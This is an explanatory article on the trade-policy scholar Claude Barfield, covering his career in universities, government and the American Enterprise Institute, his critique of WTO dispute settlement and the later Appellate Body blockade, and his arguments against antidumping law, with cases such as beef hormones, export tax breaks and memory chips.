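# Claude Barfield: his career and his work on trade and technology policy

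## Barfield's career in universities, government and the American Enterprise Institute

Claude Barfield is an American scholar of trade and technology policy. He taught at universities in the 1960s, reported for a Washington magazine in the early 1970s, and worked in the executive branch and the Senate later that decade. He has spent most of the years since at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington. His books include *Free Trade, Sovereignty, Democracy* (2001), on how the World Trade Organization settles disputes, and *High-Tech Protectionism* (2003), which attacks the laws that let governments put extra duties on imports they judge to be unfairly cheap.

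The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers trade rules among its member governments and adjudicates their disputes. In 1995 it took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar agreement under which governments held eight rounds of negotiations between 1947 and 1994, as the law professor Alan Sykes recounts in *Lessons for Designing a Better Trading System* (Freedom Frequency, August 2026). The last of those rounds, the Uruguay Round, lowered tariffs. Barfield's *WTO Dispute Settlement System in Need of Change* (2005) described how it also extended trade rules to domestic policy on health and safety standards, banking, telecommunications and intellectual property. Much of his writing on trade concerns the consequences of that extension.

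### Universities and journalism

The fullest dated list of his posts is in *Claude Barfield*, a profile by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. The profile also lists a BA from Johns Hopkins University and an MA and PhD from Northwestern University, without years or subjects. *Barfield, Claude E*, a record in VIAF, which pools the catalogues of national libraries, gives his year of birth as 1935.

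His 1965 dissertation was titled *The Democratic Party in Congress, 1909–1913*, which suggests a doctorate in history or political science, though no source names the field. In 1970 he published "Our Share of the Booty", an article on the same period about the Democrats, the Payne-Aldrich tariff of 1909 and "Cannonism", Speaker Joseph Cannon's tight control of the House of Representatives. He thus wrote about a tariff long before he worked on trade policy, but he treated it as an episode in congressional politics. His later books on trade retain some of this political focus, covering who gets to make the rules as well as what the rules cost.

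ITIF lists him on the faculty of Yale University from 1962 to 1969, so he had been teaching there for about three years when he finished his dissertation. It also lists him at the University of Munich in 1968–69. A year's leave from Yale would explain the overlap, but no source confirms it. He also taught at Wabash College, a small men's college in Indiana. Only his profile for the Asan Plenum, a policy conference in Seoul, mentions this, and it gives no dates. Based on ITIF's list, he could have taught at Wabash before 1962 or between Yale and his next job.

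From 1970 to 1974, Barfield was a reporter at *National Journal*, a Washington magazine that covers the federal government for people who deal with it professionally.

### Government posts

Barfield entered government in 1974 as deputy assistant secretary for research at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which runs federal housing programmes and aid to cities. The person in that post helps choose and oversee the studies of housing and urban policy that the department pays for.

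Barfield left in 1977 to become a professional staff member of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, where he stayed until 1979. The committee dealt with the organisation of the executive branch and the federal government's relations with states and cities. Its professional staff members prepare hearings, investigate agencies, and draft bills and reports for the senators.

His third post was as co-staff director of the President's Commission for a National Agenda for the Eighties (1979–81), an advisory body that President Jimmy Carter set up to identify the problems the country would face in the coming decade. Barfield jointly ran the staff who did research and drafting for the commissioners. His profiles give only titles and dates for all three posts, so his own part in the work is unclear.

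His writing just afterwards shows what he had taken from those years. His 1981 article *Unsnarling Federal Grant System* argued that Washington imposes on state and local governments less through direct orders than through conditions attached to grants, which on paper they are free to refuse. The orders were still costly. In a study he cited of seven local jurisdictions, five federal mandates cost an average of $25 a head in 1978, about as much as the same places received from Washington in general revenue sharing. Also in 1981, AEI published *Rethinking Federalism*, his 99-page book on block grants, which are lump sums that leave the states more discretion over spending. Whelan (1983) reviewed it in the *American Political Science Review*, together with a book on how local governments cope with fiscal stress.

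Barfield first worked on trade policy in his next position, as a consultant to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) from 1982 to 1985. USTR negotiates trade agreements for the United States and advises the president on trade. As a consultant, Barfield gave advice but held no office there, did not negotiate, and had no authority to commit the government. The Cato Institute's obituary *Clayton Yeutter, RIP* describes some of the trade representative's own work. Yeutter, who took the post in 1985, the year Barfield's consultancy ended, oversaw the implementation of the first American bilateral free trade agreement, with Israel, and launched the negotiations with Canada.

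No reliable account exists of what he advised on. *Claude Barfield*, a profile by the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI), lists China, East Asia, intellectual property and the WTO as his research subjects while he was a consultant, but the WTO did not exist until ten years after the consultancy ended. KEI probably merged two sentences, since ITIF gives nearly the same list as a description of his research in general.

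KEI also puts the consultancy before his arrival at AEI, as does *What's Old Is New Again* (Pethokoukis 2018), the introduction to an AEI podcast. This order is too simple, because the author's note to the 1981 article on grants lists Barfield as a visiting fellow at AEI a year before ITIF says he started at USTR. Either he did both jobs at once, as consultants often do, or he left AEI for a time and came back. No source gives the year he joined AEI's permanent staff.

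### The American Enterprise Institute

AEI is a private institute whose scholars study public policy and try to influence it. They write papers, books and articles and, according to Ballotpedia's *American Enterprise Institute*, testify before Congress. In its statement of purpose, AEI says its work is grounded in a belief in "democracy, free enterprise, American strength and global leadership". These commitments can conflict over trade in advanced technology with a rival state, a difficulty that comes up in Barfield's later work.

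His usual title there was resident scholar. By July 2005 he was also director of science and technology policy studies, and he used that title when he testified that month about the WTO and American sovereignty before a Senate subcommittee. Its parent committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, is the successor of the one that had employed him in the 1970s. He wrote about trade as a scholar of the WTO and, as his second title suggests, also followed research funding, patents and the high-technology industries, where many of the hardest trade disputes of the 1980s and 1990s arose.

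The sources do not establish Barfield's current title or when his directorship began and ended. Pethokoukis introduced him in 2018 as a resident scholar in international trade policy, science and technology, without mentioning the directorship. *The Twilight of US Trade Leadership* (Barfield, 2024), which appeared under AEI's name in February 2024, is the latest dated evidence of his work there. AEI has meanwhile reorganised its research areas. When it published *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), its website grouped research into domestic, economic, foreign and defence, and social and constitutional studies, with technology and science as one field within domestic policy. AEI placed the article, which concerns technology and trade with China, under foreign and defence policy.

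### Publications

Barfield's first books at AEI grew out of his time in government. *Science Policy from Ford to Reagan* (Barfield 1982) compared how three administrations handled federal support for science, and its publisher described it as the first book to do so. Barfield knew two of the three from inside, having worked in a department under Gerald Ford and for a commission under Carter, but Ronald Reagan had been in office for barely a year. He then turned to industrial policy, meaning government action to build up or protect chosen industries through subsidies, public research money or shelter from imports. In the mid-1980s many American politicians wanted to copy what they took to be Japan's success with it. *The Politics of Industrial Policy* (Barfield and Schambra 1986) collected essays on the question, and a volume with the economist John Makin, *Trade Policy and U.S. Competitiveness*,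 followed a year later. He remained interested in the subject, and ITIF lists him in an April 2010 debate on whether the United States can and should "pick winners".

In the article he gave the Senate in 2005, Barfield called himself a strong opponent of any subsidy for exporters and said he would abolish the programmes of the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, as corporate welfare. Public money for research is a harder case for someone with those views, because a firm that makes a discovery often cannot keep all the gains from it and so may spend too little on research. Barfield (1997) took up that case in *Science for the Twenty-First Century*, returning to the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush, Franklin Roosevelt's science adviser, had argued for federal support of basic research. The volume discusses what part the government should play in the pursuit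 of advanced technology and high-technology jobs. *Biotechnology and the Patent System* (2007), written with John Calfee, dealt with the other usual remedy, giving inventors a temporary monopoly.

By the 1990s trade had become his main subject. RePEc's *Claude Barfield*, an entry in a database of economics research, lists a volume with Mark Perlman on American trade with a uniting Europe (1992), one on the regulation of international financial markets (1996) and an article against a transatlantic free trade agreement (1998). VIAF also lists work on insurance and other services, which the Uruguay Round had just brought under trade rules. The books on the WTO and on antidumping followed in 2001 and 2003, and a shorter article restated each book's case for reform.

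RePEc also counts citations, but its counts need to be read with some care. The 1996 volume on financial markets has by far the longest list of citing papers, most of them by banking economists with no evident interest in Barfield's views on trade. The volume has several contributors, so these economists may well have been interested in only one chapter. RePEc matches citations by machine and warns that it has analysed only a minority of works. It lists only one work as citing *Swap*, his primer on trade, and that match is almost certainly false because the work is a treatise on pricing financial swaps.

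*Swap: How Trade Works* (2011), written with the economist Philip Levy, is the most elementary of Barfield's books. KEI describes it as a concise introduction to the principles of world economics. As the title suggests, it treats international trade as an exchange in which each side gives up something to get something it values more. His other books largely take the case for open trade as given and argue about institutions, so a newcomer might start with this one.

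From about 2007 Barfield wrote more and more about Asia, where governments were making trade agreements with one another while WTO negotiations stalled. He published an article on what the Obama administration's trade politics meant for Asian regionalism (2009) and papers for KEI on trade between the United States and South Korea (2011), a proposed agreement among China, Japan and Korea (2013), and Donald Trump's trade policy (2017). Another KEI paper described 2013 as a year of decision because several large agreements were under negotiation at once. The two most important were the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which the United States led and China stayed out of, and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which included China but not the United States.

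Barfield supported the TPP with reservations. After the negotiations ended, he wrote of "a good deal of hype" about the first twenty-first-century trade pact, in a piece listed in The Cipher Brief's *Claude Barfield*. But he thought leaving it was a serious mistake. In the 2024 essay, he named Trump's withdrawal as one of two especially damaging decisions, the other being the steel and aluminium tariffs that Trump justified on national security grounds. The remaining members went ahead without the United States, and China has applied to join them.

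The same essay criticises Joe Biden nearly as harshly. Biden's substitute for the TPP was the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, whose trade talks failed in November 2023. Barfield argues that they failed because Washington asked Asian governments for politically difficult promises on labour rights and the environment but would not open its own market any further in return. He considers it worse that Washington stopped defending the free flow of data across borders in WTO talks on electronic commerce. Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai, argued that the older agreements had sent jobs abroad and ruined communities at home. Barfield responds mainly with arguments about growth and strategy, and says somewhat less about the towns Tai had in mind. He points out that other countries were signing agreements while the United States stood aside.

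He expected little better from 2025, whoever won the election. Trump won, and his second administration put duties on goods from allies as well as from China. By August 2026 Sykes was describing the whole multilateral system as "now unraveling", with the United States in the lead. But he added that the WTO's problems, which Barfield had been writing about since 2001, went well beyond U.S. actions.

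## Free Trade, Sovereignty, Democracy and the reform of WTO rulings

Barfield's 2001 book, *Free Trade, Sovereignty, Democracy*, argued that the WTO's system for settling disputes could not last in the form governments gave it in 1995. He repeated the argument in 2002 in a short article for the journal *Intereconomics*, and later gave the article to the Senate. His concern is that WTO judges can settle a question quickly and finally, while the governments responsible for writing the rules can hardly change them.

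Trade lawyers responded to the argument quickly. Steger's *Free Trade, Sovereignty, Democracy* (2002) is a six-page review of the book in the *Journal of International Economic Law*. In *Problems with WTO Dispute Settlement*, Wolff (2001) responded heading by heading to a journal article that Barfield had published under the book's title, and called Barfield's analysis timely and important.

### From diplomacy to binding rulings

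Under GATT, a panel heard one government's complaint against another and wrote a report. The report had full legal force only if the member governments adopted it by consensus. *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* (2004) points out that this consensus had to include the losing government, which could therefore block the ruling. Barfield describes two schools of thought. Pragmatists, most of them European, wanted disputes to end in conciliation, and he quotes a Swiss head of GATT who said in the 1980s that it was "not our job to determine who is right and wrong". Legalists, led by Americans, thought binding rules would make trade fairer and more predictable.

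The legalists largely won. Since 1995, the losing side in a panel case has been able to appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats. The final ruling takes effect unless WTO members reject it by consensus, which would have to include the winner. Changing the underlying rule, or issuing an official interpretation of it, requires a consensus or a three-fourths majority. In practice, members hardly consider voting. In *The Transformation of World Trade* (2005), the law professor Joost Pauwelyn noted that in the WTO's first ten years they had never resorted to a majority vote when consensus failed.

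Barfield infers that governments which cannot change a rule by negotiation will try to change it by suing. Negotiators who could not agree often settled for wording that hid their disagreement, which encourages such suits because a judge must then choose a meaning the governments never agreed on. The Uruguay Round also made rulings more consequential by extending the rules into domestic policy. A tariff ruling affects trade at the border, whereas a food safety ruling may require a country to rewrite its own regulations.

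He calls the result a constitutional flaw. The delegates who negotiate at the WTO mostly answer to elected governments, but when judges in effect legislate, voters cannot remove them and legislatures have no practical way to reverse their rulings. He also argues that litigation becomes tempting once a case is winnable, and that the consultations before a lawsuit lose their value because either side may later use the other's admissions against it.

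*Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* gives further examples of gap-filling that Barfield did not use. During the Uruguay Round, American negotiators rejected a test that would have required national authorities to measure how much of an industry's injury came from imports and how much from other causes. They wanted to keep a looser American method for deciding on safeguards, which are temporary protection against a surge of imports. The article counts later Appellate Body decisions on American safeguards for lamb, wheat gluten and steel pipe as lawmaking. Nearly all its examples favoured more open markets, so Barfield, a free trader, was objecting to a process that often produced results he might have liked.

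The figures on outcomes give his argument less support. From 1980 to 1994, 82% of the 109 GATT reports that governments adopted found at least one national measure in breach of the rules. For WTO cases begun before 2001, the share was 89% of 152, and the difference is not statistically significant. However, the comparison omits GATT reports that the losing government blocked, and a count of wins is weak evidence of how the judges reasoned.

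Pauwelyn, who had worked as a legal officer at the WTO, denies that the mismatch is a flaw. He argues that governments gave up their veto over rulings because they kept their veto over new rules. A government that cannot escape a rule once it exists will want more say in making it, so strong courts and slow negotiations go together. This explains well how the system arose, but the bargain depends on judges applying the rules to which governments agreed. If judges add obligations of their own, as Barfield feared, a veto over new rules protects governments much less. Pauwelyn shares some of this concern. He calls the arrangement logical though not necessarily optimal, and thinks the WTO has too little political participation to support such strict law.

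### Beef hormones and export taxes

Barfield tests his argument on two disputes between the United States and the European Union. The first concerned Europe's refusal to import American beef from cattle treated with hormones. Europe relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a possible harm before science has established it. As Barfield reads them, WTO rules require at least some scientific justification and allow precaution only provisionally, while more data are gathered.

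By Barfield's account, the Appellate Body upheld the need for scientific evidence but let governments also weigh social and economic considerations, including public opinion. It said the precautionary principle had not yet become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, but left open that it might later. Europe lost the case but kept its ban, at a cost he put at over $100 million.

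Barfield thought it folly to promise a legally correct answer where two societies disagree about how to handle risk. The case also raised questions that could alter the rights of every WTO member, and he did not think judges should decide those alone. The judges may not have overreached on precaution, though. By his own account, they declined to settle the precautionary principle's status for good, which is close to the restraint he recommends elsewhere, yet he dismisses the decision as a hodgepodge. The stand-off afterwards is better evidence for his view, because Europe still kept the beef out after the United States won its ruling.

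The second dispute was about tax. The United States generally taxes its companies on their worldwide income, while European countries generally tax only what companies earn at home, so a European exporter with profits abroad can pay less tax than an American one in the same position. The US government tried for decades to give its exporters part of the same exemption. The best-known version worked through entities called foreign sales corporations, which gave "the FSC cases" their name.

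The tax dispute began under GATT in the 1970s, with complaints from both sides. The American system and those of several European countries were all found to breach the rules. In 1981 governments reached an Understanding that exporting countries need not tax economic processes outside their borders, including export transactions. The EU nevertheless challenged the American tax regime about fifteen years later. A panel and the Appellate Body ruled for the EU, Congress rewrote the law, and the EU won again. Barfield says that in the second case the Appellate Body assumed a clear line between foreign and domestic income, and struck down the new law because its formulas partly mixed the two.

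His first objection is that the judges disregarded a political settlement that had ample legal standing. He also questions their competence, quoting the trade and tax expert Gary Hufbauer, who thought that only a first-year law student with little knowledge of tax could have advanced such an interpretation. Barfield was not defending the tax break, and his opposition to all export subsidies makes his criticism of the judges more credible. But his position has a drawback, since a more deferential tribunal would have left in place a policy he considers wrong.

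Two disputes are weak evidence that a whole system is unsustainable. In *Is the WTO Dispute Settlement System Fair?* (Ikenson and Lighthizer 2007), a written debate on the system's record, Daniel Ikenson of the Cato Institute counted 358 disputes in twelve years and claimed that every concluded case had ended in compliance or some other resolution. That is a strong record, even allowing for an advocate's optimism. Barfield would presumably reply that the most bitter cases matter most, because they could drive a major power out of the system.

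### Four remedies

Barfield offers four reforms, which the WTO could adopt singly or together. Directed mediation is the mildest in form. The WTO's director-general, or a committee of the Dispute Settlement Body (the meeting of all members that oversees disputes), could order two governments to settle by negotiation, mediation or outside arbitration. They could do so if a dispute was divisive enough to damage the WTO permanently, or if the text clearly hid a deep disagreement. The 1981 Understanding, part of his own evidence, is a decent precedent because it kept the tax dispute out of litigation for about fifteen years, although it did not hold in the end.

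The most drastic reform would let a minority of WTO members block a ruling until governments had negotiated the issue. At least one third of the members would have to object, and together they would have to account for at least a quarter of trade among WTO members. With 150 members, that means 50 objections, so the United States could not block a ruling alone, whatever its share of trade.

Robert Hudec, a professor at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy who had spent years compiling the record of GATT disputes, rejected this idea in *Free trade, sovereignty, democracy* (2002), a review article named after the book. In a passage that Pauwelyn quotes, he predicted that governments "would never be able to employ such a blocking power objectively". He expected that every ruling would pass through a political filter and that WTO law would resemble "the spider's web that catches only middle-sized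 flies".

The double threshold partly answers Hudec's objection, since no single power could block a ruling alone. But some members could find 49 allies much more easily than others. A large economy can offer aid or market access in return for support, while a small exporter has little to offer. Pauwelyn expects governments to help block each other's defeats, and expects panels to start writing rulings with the vote in mind. Blocks would probably be rare, but the governments best able to use them would be those that least need protection from the WTO.

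Pauwelyn also argues from history that blocking drove the United States to punish trading partners unilaterally in the GATT years, and that Washington would not have signed the WTO treaty without an end to it. Pauwelyn's comparison is too hasty, because GATT let a single losing party block a ruling, while Barfield would require a third of the membership. Pauwelyn cites Hudec's statistics, which show that about 80% of GATT cases ended satisfactorily despite the veto. That supports Barfield's view of diplomacy. But by the late 1980s and early 1990s, governments were blocking some 40% of disputes, especially those over non-tariff barriers, and the WTO's wider rules have since increased the number of such disputes. Pauwelyn does concede that Barfield's proposal might make governments more willing to agree to new rules, because the rules would bind them less tightly.

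The remaining two reforms are instructions to judges. The first, *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"), would let a panel or the Appellate Body declare that the rules do not settle a question and return it to the WTO's General Council or to a round of trade negotiations. Some lawyers object that judges have a duty to fill gaps, or that international law always contains an answer. Barfield replies that WTO rules are widely agreed to be incomplete. The second, the political question doctrine, comes from the US Supreme Court, which uses it to leave some deeply divisive matters to the elected branches. He thinks the case for it is even stronger internationally, where judges have a weaker claim to legitimacy than judges in a democracy.

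Both doctrines favor the defendant. The General Council works by consensus, so it may leave an unclear question unanswered, and the defendant keeps the challenged measure in the meantime. Europe would have kept its beef ban without losing a case, and American exporters would have kept their tax break.

Barfield returned to both doctrines in 2010, in an exchange with the economist Simon Evenett that *Evenett and Barfield on the Limits of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2010) reproduces and discusses. Evenett had argued that governments should stop bringing cases in which the loser was unlikely to comply, such as those over aircraft subsidies. Barfield agreed and added genetically modified food and climate change to the list of subjects that were dangerous to litigate. He admitted that reform would be hard, because Europe now had its own trade lawyers with a stake in litigation. The blog's commentary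 is sympathetic to his ideas in theory but doubts that WTO members could agree on a workable version, since it has proved hard to define which subjects should not be litigated. It also warns, in reply to Evenett, that a government might escape complaints just by stressing how much an issue matters at home, a danger that also applies to a political question doctrine.

The two sides are closer on judicial restraint than the argument over the block suggests. Hudec wrote that courts already have legal tools for deflecting pressure to legislate, and he preferred to deal with problem cases as they came up. Pauwelyn lists *non liquet* itself among the acceptable techniques. He also gives an example of judges backing down without a formal veto, in which the Appellate Body stopped drawing information from outsiders' briefs after members protested in 2000 at its willingness to accept them. Barfield,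 unlike these critics, wanted a formal instruction from governments.

In *Irritating Reading*, a review for the *Asian Wall Street Journal*, the journalist Rushford praised Barfield for making him re-examine a subject he thought he understood, but sided with critics who wanted to build more political support for the rulings. He asked how anyone could expect Beijing to obey the law if Washington and Brussels would not. China had by then agreed to the WTO's rules, so the question was practical, and Barfield's remedies do not really address it.

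### Does the WTO take away American sovereignty?

Barfield presented his article in 2005 at a Senate hearing titled "Securing American Sovereignty". The Cato Institute, which like Barfield favours open trade, argues that WTO membership does not threaten American sovereignty and that joining is a wise exercise of it. The WTO cannot fine a member, change its tariffs or rewrite its laws. If a government ignores a ruling, the WTO can only authorise the winner to impose trade sanctions, which governments could always impose on each other. The United States can also veto any new agreement, and the charter exempts broad categories of restriction, including those for national security and public health.

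This argument is right about enforcement, as Europe showed by keeping its ban in the beef case, but it answers only part of Barfield's argument. Cato describes the WTO as arbitrating by rules that all members have agreed to follow, while Barfield disputes that its judges stay within those rules. Members' power to veto new agreements does not protect them from judges reinterpreting existing ones.

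In the 2007 debate Ikenson made the same point about compliance, and Lighthizer, a trade lawyer who had served in the Reagan administration, had a good reply. He observed that defenders of the WTO say its rulings cannot compel anyone, then predict disaster if the United States ignores one. Both claims can be true, because a country may be legally free to ignore a ruling and still face serious retaliation and loss of trust. These consequences leave its legal sovereignty intact but make it harder to exercise, and Barfield's complaint is easiest to defend when it concerns who decides how severe they are.

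### The end of appeals

The Appellate Body eventually broke down because the United States blocked appointments to it, which none of Barfield's four remedies involved. Appointments require a consensus in the Dispute Settlement Body, so one government can prevent them. The United States began to do so under Barack Obama, according to CSIS's *Salvaging the World Trade Organization*, and went much further under Donald Trump. As members' terms expired, they were not replaced, and by December 2019, the Council on Foreign Relations notes, too few remained to decide cases.

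Washington complained about procedure, for example that the Appellate Body missed deadlines and let members whose terms had ended finish their cases. It also complained that the body's interpretations went beyond what governments had negotiated in the Uruguay Round. Barfield had said much the same in his 2001 book, but so had many others, some of them earlier. In 1995, Senator Robert Dole proposed an American commission to review certain Appellate Body decisions.

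The closest link between Barfield and the blockade is Lighthizer, Trump's trade representative in 2019, who had quoted Barfield's attack on the FSC rulings in the 2007 debate. But Barfield was one of many critics Lighthizer listed, and Lighthizer's main grievance was the WTO's treatment of American antidumping and similar laws. Barfield wanted to weaken those laws. *The Impending Dejudicialization of the WTO Dispute Settlement System?* (2019) cites Barfield's 2001 journal article, so scholars still connected him with the subject, but no evidence shows that his book influenced the decision to block appointments.

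The outcome is also harsher than anything Barfield proposed. Under his block, the United States could not have set aside even one ruling by itself, but it disabled the whole appeal stage by refusing appointments. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a tribunal with no members, which leaves the ruling pending indefinitely. This comes close to restoring the veto that losing governments had in the GATT years. Wolff (2022), the lawyer who had welcomed Barfield's analysis in 2001, wrote that about two thirds of WTO members, including the United States, had no assurance that rulings in their disputes would be binding. The rest had joined a separate arrangement.

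Barfield's forecast that the system was politically unsustainable looks fairly good, although he expected a broad crisis of democratic legitimacy, and instead one powerful member blocked appointments against the wishes of most of the others. In February 2026 the United States rejected for the 95th time a proposal, by then backed by 130 countries, to start filling the seven vacancies on the Appellate Body. At the same meeting it appealed a panel ruling on its own tax credits to that body, which had no members, according to Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) repeated that Washington's fundamental concerns "have not been addressed". The count reached 98 in June, according to Kanth (2026), *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, and Law360's *US Blocks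 WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported the hundredth refusal later in the year.

No comment by Barfield on the blockade has been found, although he may well have made one. Governments continue to bring cases. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties. If Brazil gets its panel and wins, the United States can appeal, but the blockade will leave no one to hear the appeal.

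## High-Tech Protectionism and the case against antidumping law

In *High-Tech Protectionism* (2003), Barfield attacked the antidumping laws that Lighthizer defended and described the harm the US government did by using them to protect important manufacturing industries. He condensed and extended the argument in *Antidumping* (2004), a paper for a University of Michigan symposium on a century of such laws.

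Legally, a firm dumps when it exports a product for less than it charges at home, or for less than the full cost of making it. If the imports also injure a domestic industry, the importing government may impose an antidumping duty. The law does not require any intent to ruin rivals, though the word "dumping" suggests it, and much of Barfield's case depends on this difference.

### How an American case runs

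A case usually begins when a domestic industry files a petition. The Commerce Department then decides whether foreign firms are dumping, and by how much. It compares the export price with a "fair value", normally the price in the exporter's home market. If many sales there are below cost, it can disregard them and construct a value from the exporter's costs plus a profit. The International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent agency, decides whether the imports have caused or threaten "material injury" to the American industry. If both agencies find against the imports, the government charges a duty equal to the dumping margin, the gap between fair value and the export price.

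Barfield calls the Commerce Department's stage of an antidumping case essentially pro forma. By his count, the department found dumping in 804 of 837 petitions between 1980 and 1997, or 96%. *The Growing Problem of Antidumping Protection* (Prusa, 2005) puts the share at about 98% over twenty-five years. The ITC turns down more petitions, but its test is also undemanding, because Congress defined material injury as any harm that is not inconsequential, immaterial or unimportant. Duties last at least five years. *Antidumping*, by the economists Mankiw and Swagel (2005), reports that Commerce lifted them in only two of the 314 cases it reviewed between 1998 and 2000. Both men had served in George W. Bush's administration, and Swagel was by then Barfield's colleague at AEI.

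The way officials calculate dumping margins is better evidence of bias than petitioners' high success rate, since petitioners presumably choose their targets with care. Under a practice called zeroing, officials count the margin on each sale below fair value but treat the margin on each sale above it as zero. Mankiw and Swagel imagine a firm that charges $10 at home and $8 in the United States for half the year, then reverses the two prices. The firm averages $9 in both markets, but zeroing gives it a margin of $2 for the first half-year and zero for the second, for an average of $1.

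### When cheap exports do harm

Barfield accepts that some dumping is harmful. In predatory dumping, a firm sells cheaply abroad until its rivals close and then charges monopoly prices. For this to work, the firm needs a large, protected home market and a chance to win a large share of the foreign market. If there are several exporters, they must collude. New competitors must also find it hard to enter, because the higher prices would otherwise attract them.

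In strategic dumping, a closed home market gives exporters a sales volume that their foreign rivals cannot match. Where research is expensive, or where costs fall as a firm gains experience, that volume lowers the cost of each unit and may eventually give the exporters market power, even if they have no plan to bankrupt anyone.

Other low export prices usually do no lasting damage to competition. A firm may charge less in a market where demand is weaker, or sell its surplus abroad in a slump. A state-owned exporter may cut prices to earn hard currency. A maker of a new high-technology product may price it below its initial cost because it expects costs to fall steeply as production grows. American law allows duties in all these cases, whatever the reason for the low price.

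The legal test for dumping can differ greatly from the economic one. In an invented example, a foreign firm sells a memory chip for $4 both at home and in the United States, and each additional chip costs $2 to make. Including a share of research and factory costs, the full cost is $5 per chip. An 8% profit, the minimum that American law added in the 1980s, brings the total to $5.40. Because the home sales are below full cost, Commerce can disregard them and use $5.40 as fair value. The dumping margin is then $1.40, or 35% of the export price.

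Yet the firm charges everyone the same price and earns $2 on each chip towards its fixed costs. In a slump, refusing the sale would leave it worse off. Prusa explains that antitrust authorities look for prices below marginal cost, or below average variable cost as a substitute. The firm's price is well above both. An American chipmaker with the same costs could legally charge the same $4. Barfield regards that difference as a breach of national treatment, the principle that a country's law should treat foreign and domestic firms alike.

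### Four industries

Barfield thinks antidumping duties work poorly in any industry and especially badly in high technology, for three reasons. Products date quickly, so a chip may be obsolete before the case against it ends. Manufacturers buy components from many countries, and a duty that helps an American maker of parts can hurt American firms that buy those parts. Governments are bad at identifying "strategic" industries, because what looks strategic one year is often an ordinary commodity a few years later.

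Flat-panel displays are the clearest example of the problem with duties on components. In 1991 the United States imposed duties of 62.7% on imported displays but not on imported computers that contained them. Mankiw and Swagel report that Toshiba then closed a plant in California and opened one in Japan, and that Apple, which had planned to assemble laptops in Colorado, assembled them in Ireland instead. Barfield says the duties displaced thousands of American workers.

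His paper draws conclusions about supercomputers but gives no figures. He says that political intervention corrupted the legal process, that new technology made the original action irrelevant, and that American competitiveness did not depend on protecting the industry.

Steel is an odd fit for a book on high technology, but Barfield included it on the premise that the surviving parts of the industry would adopt new technologies. He reports an estimate, without naming its source, that intervention in steel cost American taxpayers between $46 billion and $74 billion. The range apparently covers a long history of government help, so antidumping duties would account for only part of it. Steel buyers, rather than taxpayers, also bear much of the cost of import barriers. The general point that protecting steel is costly is easier to defend, because far more people work in industries that use steel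 than in those that make it. In early 2005, according to Mankiw and Swagel, steel producers employed just under 160,000 people, while makers of metal products, machinery and transport equipment employed about 4.4 million.

The memory-chip case matters most to Barfield's argument. He estimates that antidumping actions transferred $4–5 billion from American computer companies and consumers to Japanese chipmakers. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996), written years before Barfield's book, gives a detailed history of the dispute. Irwin is not entirely neutral, since he had worked for Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, where many doubted the industry's case, and AEI's press had published his book against import targets.

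The dispute reached a crisis in 1985, when computer sales fell and chip prices collapsed. A chip that sold for about $3 in early 1984 cost 75 cents by mid-1985. Most American producers stopped making DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. Micron, a small company in Idaho, filed an antidumping petition. Three larger firms filed another on EPROMs, a different type of memory chip, and Commerce opened its own case on newer DRAMs. Its preliminary dumping margins reached 188% for EPROMs and averaged about 40% for the newer DRAMs.

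Japan settled in July 1986 to avoid permanent duties. It agreed to stop its firms from dumping, and the Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each firm. The US government soon complained that Japanese firms were still dumping in other countries and that American chipmakers were selling too little in Japan. In April 1987 Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. The Japanese trade ministry had already asked its firms to cut output, and they now became more willing to comply. Demand for computers then recovered, and the price of one common DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later.

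The settlement could enrich the Japanese firms it targeted because they kept the extra money buyers paid as a result of minimum prices and smaller output. With a duty, the US Treasury would have collected that money. One estimate Irwin cites puts Japanese profits on a single generation of DRAMs at $1.2 billion in 1988. Another, which is only rough, puts the gain to foreign producers at $835 million and the loss to American consumers at $1.2 billion.

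Irwin's history therefore supports Barfield on the direction of the transfer but not on its size. The estimates may cover different chips and years, and Barfield's paper does not show how he reached $4–5 billion. Strong demand also accounts for much of the price rise. At least one petitioner gained, as Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But the companies that had stopped making DRAMs did not resume, and a rough calculation suggests that for each job saved in DRAM production, one was lost in computer manufacturing.

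### The sanctuary-market defence

Defenders of antidumping law respond to the charge that it punishes normal pricing by arguing that low export prices are often a symptom of a sanctuary market, a home market closed to foreign rivals. A firm can earn high profits there that let it sell cheaply abroad. The Bush administration made this argument to the WTO in 2002. The Clinton administration had made a much broader version in 1998, arguing that antitrust law could not replace antidumping law because the two address different problems. Its list of foreign practices that could lead to harmful dumping included high tariffs, subsidies, limits on investment, lax competition rules and laws that protect workers from dismissal.

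Barfield replies to each item on the Clinton list. Governments agreed their tariffs in trade negotiations, and the WTO has separate rules on subsidies. The United States itself restricts foreign investment in airlines and telecommunications. American companies such as IBM long priced their own chips to make their computers more competitive, and the government never objected. If job protection counts as an unfair advantage, most of the European Union has the same advantage. He is persuasive on labour law, but his reply on tariffs is incomplete, because a tariff that a government has every right to impose may still give its exporters an advantage that their rivals cannot match.

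Thomas Howell develops that possibility in *Dumping* (1997), a chapter in a National Academies volume. Howell was a lawyer at Dewey Ballantine, which represented the American chip industry in its 1985 complaint about access to the Japanese market. He names Barfield among the critics he is answering and quotes a 1993 newspaper article in which Barfield called antidumping measures "the chemical weapons of the trade wars". Howell complains that such critics hardly ever examine actual episodes of dumping.

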